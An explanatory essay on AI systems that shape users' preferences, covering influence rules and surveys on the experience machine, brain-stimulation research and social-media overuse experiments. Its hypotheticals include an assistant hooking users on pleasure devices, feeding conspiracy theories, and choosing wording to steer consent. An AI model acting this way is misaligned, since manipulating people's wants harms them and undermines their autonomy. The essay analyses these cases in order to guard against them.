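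Addictive pleasures may make someone worse off both at first and later on. Suppose Maya builds up tolerance, so that the headband is worth 100 on her second evening with it and 20 less each evening after that. Giving it to her from the start beats leaving her alone on any plan of three to nine evenings, but on a plan of ten it totals 80 against 100. Even the ten-evening horizon doesn't rule out the headband, because the assistant can leave her alone for four evenings and introduce it on the fifth. That plan totals 240, because the worst evenings come after it has ended.

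A short horizon also doesn't help someone who is already hooked. An AI that looks only one step ahead leaves the original Bob alone, but if Bob already wants conspiracy theories, it keeps feeding them to him. It would also make a poor cello teacher, because practising scales is unpleasant and the benefit comes much later.

### Asking people how they want to change

Maya could tell her assistant which changes to her preferences she would welcome. This would be a meta-preference, a kind of second-order desire about how one's own preferences should change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express meta-preferences directly. Its reward functions score what the AI does, so a person can object to being changed only by giving a low score to the action that changes them. The researchers suggest letting people score the change itself, which might better capture what makes influence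 legitimate.

Asking people beforehand could separate cases that look the same in the numbers. Before anything happens, the AI asks Bob whether he would like to become a conspiracy theorist, and he says no. It asks Diana on a good day whether it should push her when she is tired, and she says yes. Maya allows it to teach her to like opera but forbids it to give her any pleasure she would struggle to give up. These answers are fairly easy to get, and an assistant could start acting on them right away.

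Meta-preferences can change too. Bob the conspiracy theorist has a meta-preference that the AI keep showing him conspiracies even if he loses interest in them. Counting only the meta-preferences people held before the AI influenced them would solve Bob's case but bring back lock-in. Alice's first request was a meta-preference of this sort, because she asked the assistant to ignore what she would want later. If she is still asking for fast food five years later, after her doctor has told her that she is well, it would be absurd to hold her to that request. A sensible rule would probably let people revise such instructions after a delay, and only if the AI's actions were not driving the change. The assistant or somebody else would have to judge whether that last condition was met.

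Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make a more elaborate proposal along these lines. They think it is implausible that an AI could avoid influencing what people want, and they criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits on how it may change them:

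- Inner coherence: it should not cause lasting conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should approve of the whole course of events when they look back.
- Bounded influence: their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make them more mistaken about facts that affect what they want.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of their preferences, the more it should keep their options open.

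Some of these limits would do little against a very good headband. A person whose urges conflict with her values can become coherent by giving up the values, and someone who wanted only the headband would have no inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran judge reflective endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, so the problem of manufactured consent returns. They mention that approval could instead be required over a period, and if that period began before the first evening, Maya's original objection would count. Requiring epistemic integrity would rule out Nozick's machine, because its users have false beliefs about their lives, but Maya can love her headband without believing anything false.

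Empowerment would be more useful. The assistant can't be sure what Maya will think of a pleasure she has never felt, so it should avoid anything that would leave her unable to want something else. But this limit weakens as the assistant becomes more confident that it knows what she thinks, and it might become very confident after seeing her delighted for a few weeks.

Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. At each time t, the AI compares the preferences Maya is likely to have with the ones she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and calls the distance Δ(t). It must then keep within two limits:

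Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B limits total influence, and δ_max limits influence at any one time. These limits would protect someone who has never worn the headband. Suppose her craving for it is 0 out of 10 and would rise to 8 after a week. If B were 20, the assistant would use up this budget during the third week, and a low δ_max would stop it in the first week.

The budget causes a problem if she is already addicted. Without the assistant, her craving would stay at 8 for the next ten weeks. Bringing it down to 2 for those weeks would be a distance of 6 a week and 60 in total, three times the budget, while leaving her addicted would use none of it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when people's existing preferences involve harm such as addiction. The AI may then have to intervene to preserve their agency, and someone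 has to decide which changes count as improvements. They offer the five limits as one possible set rather than a complete solution, and they leave the sizes of B and δ_max open.

### Whether the habit or the AI came first

Most of these rules agree about someone who has never worn the headband and doesn't want to. Of the eight that Carroll and colleagues compare, only the two that count moment-by-moment or final preferences would certainly hook her. So telling an AI to respect people's wishes does limit what it could do. A designer who avoids those two rules partly protects people from pleasures they don't yet want.

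The rules disagree more about someone who is already hooked. Those based on initial or short-sighted preferences now favour keeping the person supplied, as those based on moment-by-moment or final preferences already did. The rules that recommend doing nothing would free Bob, because he goes back to his old self as soon as the AI stops, but addicts seldom recover so easily. If an assistant has made Maya a video every night since January, it is also unclear whether doing nothing would mean making the video as usual or ignoring her request. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution where it is especially hard.

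The case of a child who has had an AI companion since she was four would be harder still. She has no earlier adult wishes for the AI to go back to, and we can only guess what she would have wanted without it. Whoever sets up the companion has to decide which tastes to encourage, as parents do. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person counts. For example, parents who put a four-year-old in front of a screen at every meal are also shaping what she wants, and most people think they can tell when that has gone too far.

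## Would people choose a pleasure machine, and would they enjoy it?

An adult who has never used a pleasure machine is an easier case than that child, because an AI can ask her about it beforehand. People who believe in reflective preferences expect a thoughtful person to refuse. Hedonists reply that the refusal comes from bias, and that anyone who went in would be glad they did. Researchers have tested whether people would refuse by asking them about imaginary machines. The best evidence on whether they would be glad they went in comes from rats and a few patients with electrodes in their brains.

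### Who refuses Nozick's machine

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 version of the story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Professional philosophers answer similarly. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers would not enter the machine, 13 per cent would, and the rest gave some other answer.

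So Nozick was right that most people would say no, but not always for his reasons. About a third of the students who refused were worried about something Nozick had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. Another 9 per cent said coming out every two years would be depressing, which is an objection to having too little pleasure. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although in the story those people can plug in too. Some of these students might have accepted if they had fully believed the description.

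### People who are told they are already inside

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by supposing that you are already in the machine. A stranger comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes the stranger's apology: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." You can go back to your real life, or you can stay and have your memory of the conversation wiped.

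De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, whether they would leave the machine. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, one group was told nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent chose to leave. A second group was told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 13 per cent chose to leave. The third group was told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and only half chose to leave.

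The Monaco result is surprising because Monaco presumably offered more pleasure and more reality, so anyone who cared only about those two things should have left at once. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The same bias could stop people outside the machine from entering it, in which case their refusal would not show that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he adds that people may be avoiding risk, and he points to Second Life, an online virtual world where some users find meaning and fulfilment.

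The groups were so small that the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student, so the study can't show whether a glamorous real life made people more or less willing to leave. De Brigard didn't ask any of his students Nozick's original question. Weijers compares the 13 per cent in the prison group with the 84 per cent of his own students who chose reality. Much of that difference presumably comes from the prison scenario, but Weijers admits that nobody can say how much comes from the change of students.

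People may also have good reasons to stay where they are. In a 2011 critique, the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving. A father who refuses to exchange his children for more successful ones isn't showing status quo bias. When De Brigard added that life outside was not at all like the life the students knew, the share who stayed rose from 46 to 59 per cent. When Smith asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question, 71 per cent said they would stay. Either status quo bias or attachment to the people they know could explain those numbers, because a more unfamiliar life is both a bigger change and a bigger loss.

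### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. He invented a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked readers to ignore Boris's family and friends, assume that the machine always works, and say what is best for Boris himself (full wording reprinted in Rowland, 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

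Weijers also tested versions between Nozick's story and this one, and reported the effect of each change in later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Rewriting the story to remove distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality added another 12. On these figures, the status quo accounts for less than a third of the total shift, unless it also caused the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for the stranger.

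Weijers concludes that a nearly even split is not strong evidence for or against hedonism. Rowland thinks this conclusion is still too favourable to hedonism, because Boris's machine offers a far more enjoyable life than reality does. Someone could believe that contact with reality is good for Boris and still think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and gave it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 73 chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

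Rowland's survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. He replies that only one of the 73 said so when explaining their choice, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly. A more serious difficulty is that people lose no pleasure by choosing reality in this version. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality, because there is a 1 per cent chance that reality matters too. So the 90 per cent figure doesn't show how much people value reality, although most of them did write that it matters in itself.

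Together, the two Boris studies suggest that many people would trade reality for pleasure if the terms were good enough. Suppose Maya values contact with reality at 3 units of pleasure a day. She would refuse a machine that added 2 units and accept one that added 5. She could make both choices after careful reflection, without any change in her values. People who refuse today's technology on reflection might therefore accept it once an AI had improved it enough.

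### Friends, family and pills

Weijers then tested how much of people's attachment to reality is attachment to other people. In a study he presented in 2018, 140 American adults read about a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, without illness or disability, in the company of simulated versions of their favourite people. They could accept a permanent place or never get another offer. Even though the question was about themselves, 42 per cent said accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same story, except that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. In that group, 68 per cent accepted.

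Weijers says this makes reality about half as valuable without existing relationships. But the figures show how many people chose differently, not how much they valued reality, and some may have been nearly undecided. Still, a rise of 26 percentage points is hard to explain if people mostly want contact with reality itself, because both stories offered that equally. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) leaves open whether wanting to keep the people one knows is a bias. Weijers also asks how many of the 32 per cent who still refused were attached to reality itself, and how many to familiar places or the hope of meeting new people.

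This matters more for a whole society than for Maya. If her friends spend their evenings at home with videos of their own, she has less reason to give hers up. An AI could respect each person's wishes at the time and still draw a whole town into the machines, because each person who entered one would make life outside less attractive for the others.

People's choices also depend on the form of the technology. In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would accept a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53 per cent would accept a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. This may be partly because pills are more familiar than tanks full of electrodes. It may also be because people who take the pill still see the real world and can talk to real friends, so all they lose is feelings that fit their circumstances. A wire or headband is more like the pill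 in this respect, so the high refusal rates for Nozick's machine may not apply to it.

| Study | The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's 1974 machine | 16% |
| PhilPapers | The machine, asked of philosophers | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in Monaco | 50% |
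| Weijers | Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |
| Weijers | A permanent place in a personal machine | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends already gone | 68% |

These groups differ in age, country and how the researchers found them, so small differences between rows mean little.

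### What an AI could learn by asking

Smith also objected that people answering a questionnaire aren't really facing the machine, so their answers can't show what they would do if they were. This is a good reason not to use the surveys to predict behaviour, but a weaker objection to using them as evidence of what people prefer on reflection, because people may judge the machine more calmly when it isn't in front of them.

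But ticking a box in a lecture hall takes little reflection. The philosophers had presumably thought about the question for longer, and most of them refused. Yet Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, found that philosophers share the biases that affect everyone else. Their answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople had disregarded or embellished some part of the story. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Philosophers have also read textbooks that present refusal as the obvious answer, which may have influenced them.

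The philosopher's mention of a husband and son may be the most important part of the answer for an AI that respects wishes, even though it is a distraction for someone testing a theory of well-being. Several of the surveys told people to ignore their families and say what would be best for themselves, or for Boris. But people can think something would be best for them and still not want it, as Heathwood does with the Brand-New Life. An AI that took the Boris result as permission would be relying on answers from people who had set aside some of their reasons for refusing.

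An AI trying to get Maya to say yes could also choose its wording. It could describe a pill instead of a tank, or mention that her friends had already gone. It could put her in the machine first and ask afterwards, since about half of De Brigard's students would have stayed. An honest assistant would have to ask in several ways, and if her answer changed with the wording, it should conclude that she hadn't made up her mind.

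In Weijers's study of 140 Americans, those who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as were those interested in virtual reality. He warns that this was "fishing", because he tested many traits and did not correct for the number of tests. If the link with depression is real, it would be hard for an AI to decide how much weight to give a depressed person's acceptance. That person may have the most to gain from a machine that works, but may also give a different answer after recovering.

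None of these surveys asked about the wire. Boris's machine gives him the feeling of struggling towards goals, and even of grief, so it offers a full but artificial life. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that a majority accepting a modified machine of this kind doesn't show that they are open to hedonism. The essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* does consider pure pleasure, in a version where scientists also launch the user into deep space so that nobody can ever interfere. Its claim that most people decline is based on the author's conversations, with no count of their answers.

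### Rats at the lever

The evidence on direct brain stimulation begins in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University in Montreal reported that rats would work for electric current in their brains. They had noticed that one rat kept going back to the part of a table where it had received a pulse. They then put rats in a box where each press of a lever delivered a short pulse. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour. When the experimenters switched off the current, the rats soon stopped pressing.

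In other experiments, some rats crossed an electrified floor to reach the lever. Others had only a short time each day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for current, and they chose the current and starved. Olds wrote about "pleasure centers" in the brain, and the idea that a wire can deliver pure pleasure comes in large part from these experiments.

But a rat can't describe what it feels, so its lever presses leave open whether it enjoys the current or merely craves it.

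### Patients with a button

Patients can say whether they enjoy brain stimulation. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s. His most famous patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression, whom he described in 1972. Given a button that stimulated his septal region, B-19 pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and an almost overwhelming euphoria.

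B-19 was gay, and Heath and a colleague were using the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. This was indefensible, and it also makes the reports less reliable, because the researchers hoped to see pleasure and arousal and were the ones who described what he felt. He was also just one man, and a very troubled one, and nobody could measure how much he wanted to please his doctors or to be left alone by them.

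In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who begged her family to limit her access to a brain stimulator. Her electrode was in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She used the stimulator so much that she developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. It aroused her sexually but did not bring her to orgasm. She also had frequent attacks of anxiety, and at times she drank far more water than she needed. She appears to have been addicted to the stimulator without finding it blissful.

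Kent Berridge, the neuroscientist whose work with Terry Robinson separates wanting from liking, doubts that either patient felt much pleasure. He and Morten Kringelbach point out that the published reports never quote B-19 exclaiming at how good the current felt. It made him want sex and want to press the button again. Berridge suggests that the electrodes mostly produced wanting, which could be directed at the button, at sex or, in the woman's case, perhaps even at water. He can't prove this, because nobody can go back and question the patients more carefully. People who feel a strong urge may also describe it as pleasure.

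### Turning up the liking

Berridge's doubt rests on experiments in which he and his colleagues could check for pleasure separately. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats in the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region where rats will also press a lever for current, and the rats ate eagerly. If the stimulation worked by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more when the experimenters ran sugar solution into their mouths. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

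In another experiment, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge used amphetamine, which raises dopamine. They injected a little into the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar. When a signal associated with sugar came on, the drugged rats pressed much harder than usual, but they didn't lick their lips any more than usual when they tasted the sugar. Between signals, they pressed about as much as normal, so this kind of wanting comes in bursts and depends on reminders.

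Raising liking was harder. Susana Peciña and Berridge found that an opioid injected into one spot in the nucleus accumbens, about a cubic millimetre, made rats lick their lips much more at the taste of sugar. In most of the surrounding tissue, the same drug made rats eat more without liking the taste more. Researchers call such spots hedonic hotspots and have found a few others. One is in the ventral pallidum, and when that region is badly damaged, rats react to sugar as if it were bitter.

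The hotspots are the best evidence that a device could target pleasure and not just craving, but two details limit what they show. Opioids in the nucleus accumbens hotspot made rats want food more as well as like it more, so the method did not increase liking alone. The injection also improved a taste that was already there, so a device that worked the same way might make Maya's dinner or her cello more enjoyable. That would be closer to Pearce's redesigned people than to Niven's man in the armchair.

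Lip-licking is also an indirect measure, because it shows how a rat reacts to a taste, and Berridge distinguishes that reaction from conscious pleasure. It is a further guess that the same spots govern the enjoyment of music, company or a made-to-order video.

### Newer electrodes

Surgeons now use deep brain stimulation, a steady current from implanted electrodes, to treat Parkinson's disease and, more experimentally, some psychiatric disorders. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues described three people with severe depression who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Soon after the current was turned on, one of them said he would like to visit Cologne Cathedral, and another wanted to take up bowling again. Their depression eased while the current was on and got worse when it was off. These remarks sound more like wanting than liking, but the wanting was healthy and directed at things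 other than the current. So stimulating the reward system doesn't always make people crave more stimulation.

A case that Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published in 2012 comes closer to the pleasure machine. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in the same region for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He became happier as his doctor raised the voltage, and at four volts he gave his happiness the highest possible score. At five volts he said it felt fantastic but was a bit too much, and his anxiety rose. They settled on three volts. The next day, before going home, he asked the doctor to turn it up a little so that he would be slightly happier over the coming weeks, but the doctor refused.

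Unlike B-19 when he protested, he was calm, gave a reason, and had already rejected the highest setting. His request might have been a reflective preference that his doctor had no good reason to overrule, or it might have been the first small step towards compulsive use, like that of the patient whose finger was worn from turning the dial. Nobody could tell from one patient on one evening. A doctor can refuse such a request because medicine treats illness and he was no longer ill, but an AI that respects wishes would need some other reason to refuse.

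The clearest reports of bliss involve the insula, a fold of the brain's surface hidden behind the temple. A few people with epilepsy have seizures that begin with intense joy. In 2013 Fabienne Picard and colleagues described a young woman with such seizures. When her doctors stimulated the front part of her insula while looking for the source of the seizures, she felt the same bliss, with a sensation of floating and a sweet shiver in her arms. Because she was describing how the experience felt rather than asking for more of it, her report is better evidence of liking than B-19's thousand presses.

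This is still very limited evidence. Her brain already produced bliss on its own during seizures, and stimulating the same place in other people often doesn't produce it. The current ran for seconds, and her doctors were planning epilepsy treatment, so they had no reason to leave it on for a week or give her a button to control it. Daniel Castro and Berridge later found a hedonic hotspot in the rat's insula, but it was towards the back, so it doesn't obviously match the place stimulated in her.

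### Whether anyone has shown that it can be done

A device that gives lasting liking without compulsion would have to keep people happy for months without a rising dose, and let them stop without a struggle. Nobody has shown that such a device is possible. In rats and patients, electrodes have produced compulsion, possibly with little pleasure. The case of the woman with blissful seizures suggests that electrodes can produce real pleasure for a few seconds. The German patient became happier as the voltage rose, but did not go on living with the device set to four volts.

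No one has shown that it is impossible to increase pleasure without increasing craving. If wanting can grow without liking, the two are not rigidly linked in the brain, and liking might also be able to grow without wanting. The naturally cheerful people Pearce describes seem to enjoy life without craving more of it. But their cheerfulness doesn't come from a machine, and a wire in the brain would also have to overcome the brain's tendency to adapt to whatever it gets regularly.

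This changes how we should read the surveys. Weijers treated students who doubted that the machine would work as having failed to imagine the story properly. That is fair in a thought experiment, but if Maya's assistant offered her a real wire, the same doubt would be sensible. The assistant could not tell her that she would enjoy it for long, and it would have to warn her that she might keep wanting it even after she stopped enjoying it.

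## Do people use engaging technology more than they wish to?

Pleasure machines aren't available yet, but billions of people use phones and social media, so researchers can compare how much people use them with how much they want to. In a survey for *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), 42 per cent of about 2,000 American adults said they used their smartphones the right amount. Nearly all the rest said they used them too much, and on average these people wanted to cut down by about a third.

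Someone who uses their phone exactly as much as they like might still say they use it too much, because that sounds responsible. So the three economists also ran an experiment, in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on their screens. The economists focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up about two and a half hours of the average participant's day.

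### A bonus for using less

The economists offered a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people without the offer, a fall of 39 per cent. Much of their time on the apps was evidently worth less than $2.50 an hour to them.

This doesn't show that they had been overusing the apps, since people might cut back for money even if they had been using the apps just as much as they wanted. The bonus is better evidence of habit. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes a day less. Using the apps less had made people want them less, as Becker and Murphy's theory predicts.

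But the participants didn't plan ahead as that theory supposes. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. A rational addict would have started to cut down at once, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. The participants cut down by only about 5 minutes a day, which was 12 per cent of what the economists' model predicts for people who take full account of habit. They knew the apps were habit-forming, since they predicted quite accurately that the bonus would go on affecting them after it ended, but they mostly didn't act on that knowledge before it began.

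### Limits that people set for themselves

Allcott and colleagues tested whether people used the apps more than they would choose in advance by letting another randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Nobody paid participants to set limits, and a person who always stuck to their plans would have no use for them.

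Yet 89 per cent of the group set a limit low enough to restrict them, and 78 per cent still had such a limit in the last three weeks of the experiment. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. The feature reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. The limits they chose would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use, but most people could postpone a limit when they reached it, and many did.

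In the economists' model, temptation makes a person judge an app differently at the moment of use:

In advance: u(x)

In the moment: u(x) + γx

Here x is the amount of use, u(x) is what that use is worth to the person, and γ is the strength of the temptation, which is zero for someone with no self-control problem. The extra use caused by temptation then builds a habit, which leads to more use. As a rough illustration, if temptation directly adds 22 minutes a day, and each extra minute eventually adds another 0.54 of a minute through habit, the total increase is 22 + 12 + 6 + 3 + …, or about 48 minutes a day.

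The full model also gives an estimate of 48 minutes, which means that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of people's use of the six apps. This figure is probably too low, because the model assumes that the limits removed all temptation. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. The pandemic had also just begun, and most participants said it had increased their phone use.

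If the estimate is about right, people's behaviour is a biased but still useful guide to what they want. Without any self-control problem, the average participant would still spend an hour and three-quarters a day on these apps. Participants also differ widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An AI that cut everyone's use by a third would annoy many people who were content with their use and do too little for those who most wanted help.

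### When nobody wants to leave alone

Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow published another experiment in 2020, in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 up by three or four places. Yet the median amount participants wanted for giving up Facebook was $100. It seems odd to want so much money to give up something that leaves you slightly worse off.

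Temptation could explain this, but people could also stay on a platform because their peers do, without any weakness of will. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much each student would need if the researchers were also paying the other participants at their university to leave. Finally, they asked the students to choose whether all the participants, including themselves, should leave. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent were willing to pay for this, as were 46 per cent of Instagram users.

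| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Demands $55 | Demands $47 |
| The student leaves after researchers ask the others to leave too | Demands $39 | Demands $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows show how unpleasant it is to be left out. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok counts as 0, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse, or −$79. So a student can have good reason both to keep using TikTok and to wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who would rather live without the platform why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

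An AI could easily misread such a student. It would see her open TikTok every day and infer that she liked it. If it asked her at breakfast whether to block the app, she would say no, and she would be right, because blocking it for her alone would make her life worse. In Maya's case, a calm answer might correct what the AI infers from her behaviour, but this student's calm answer agrees with her behaviour, and the AI couldn't tell from either that she would most like a change she can't make by herself.

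The researchers put the same questions to users of maps apps, who on average still wanted money to have everyone give the apps up. The students' answers about TikTok and Instagram therefore seem to reflect something particular to social media, rather than a dislike of technology companies or a wish for other people to get off their phones.

The exact shares are less certain. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The mass departure also never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Students in the Instagram study had put the chance of recruiting that many at about 45 per cent, so most of them did not think the departure was impossible.

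The middle row of the table suggests that the trap would be hard to escape. Even when most other students were leaving, the average student still wanted to be paid $39 to give up TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, students who agreed to quit together would each have a reason to go back.

Some parents have tried to solve a similar problem through the American pledge Wait Until 8th, in which families promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. Allcott and colleagues explain that the pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school and year have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone. An AI that served many people could propose arrangements like this, but an assistant that considered only one user's options would not.

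### Ranking by clicks or by answers

The phone experiments measured time, but an AI also has to decide what to show people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

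Overall, users in the study liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is evidence against the view that ranking by engagement always gives people what they don't want. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm chose angrier tweets and more attacks on the other political side, and readers felt angrier after reading them. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with the chronological feed. So for politics, at least, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

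Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' answers by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. These tweets were happier and less angry, and contained fewer attacks. But nearly all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side, and readers saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with.

Some people may want that on reflection. It seems more likely that a quick yes or no after each tweet records prejudice as well as judgement, so the stated preference would hardly be a reflective one. Nobody used the simulated feed for a week, and twenty tweets are very few to choose from. A larger supply might have included tweets from civil opponents that readers would have been glad to see. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far fewer attacks without showing people more of their own side, but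 users hadn't asked for that rule.

### How much harm the overuse does

Researchers have found only small benefits from a few weeks away from social media, whereas we would expect large ones if people's phones were making them miserable. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports two large experiments from the weeks before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first of those weeks. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041, which the magazine Reason (2025) points out was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

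Some groups may benefit more. Business Today (2026) reports an improvement of 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, in which researchers look through many groups for differences, so it needs confirmation from a new experiment.

The phone experiment had similar results. The bonus raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness, satisfaction with life, depression or anxiety. Six weeks or less may be too short to show the full effect. These experiments also can't show how people would feel if everybody left a platform, because a person who leaves while their friends stay is left out.

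Many users also benefit greatly from these products. Only 19 per cent of participants in the phone experiment thought their smartphone made their life worse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Economists usually calculate such values by asking how much people would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stays, so the collective trap could make them much too high. Still, people who want to use something less would not necessarily be better off without it.

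### Whether to call it addiction

Researchers disagree about whether heavy use of social media is an addiction. The DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, includes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but not social media addiction. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of addiction is contested, and use the word as economists do, to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem. This definition makes addiction measurable, but it also covers much milder cases than most people have in mind.

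Questionnaires can also make addiction look very common. In the phone experiment, 84 per cent of participants reported at least one sign of moderate addiction often or always. The most common sign, reported by over 70 per cent, was checking the phone immediately on waking, but some of these people were presumably turning off an alarm. Signs of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down, are harder to attribute to ordinary use, and 41 per cent reported at least one.

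The average participant doesn't clearly count as addicted in the sense used here. They used the apps more than they had planned, but gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour. The 13 per cent with more than 100 minutes of unwanted use a day are more likely to qualify, though the experiment didn't diagnose anybody. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, but a negligence verdict doesn't establish that users are addicted in a medical sense.

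An AI could use a distinction that Allcott and colleagues draw between engaging and addictive features. Both keep people watching for longer. A feature is engaging if people would choose in advance to have it, and addictive if they would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. If Maya's assistant asked her at breakfast, she would probably say she wanted tonight's video to be funnier, but she might well say she didn't want the next one to start by itself.

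### From a shared feed to a private one

Temptation and habit don't depend on other users, so they could affect how Maya watches her made-to-order videos as much as how anyone uses a feed. She would probably also underestimate how much she was going to watch. People in the phone experiment repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use.

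The size of the problem could be very different from the 31 per cent measured in 2020, before short videos spread to most platforms, among adults whose average age was 34. Videos made for one person might be much more tempting than a feed, or they might just be better, in which case Maya would want to watch more of them even after thinking about it. An experiment on existing apps can't show which effect would matter more.

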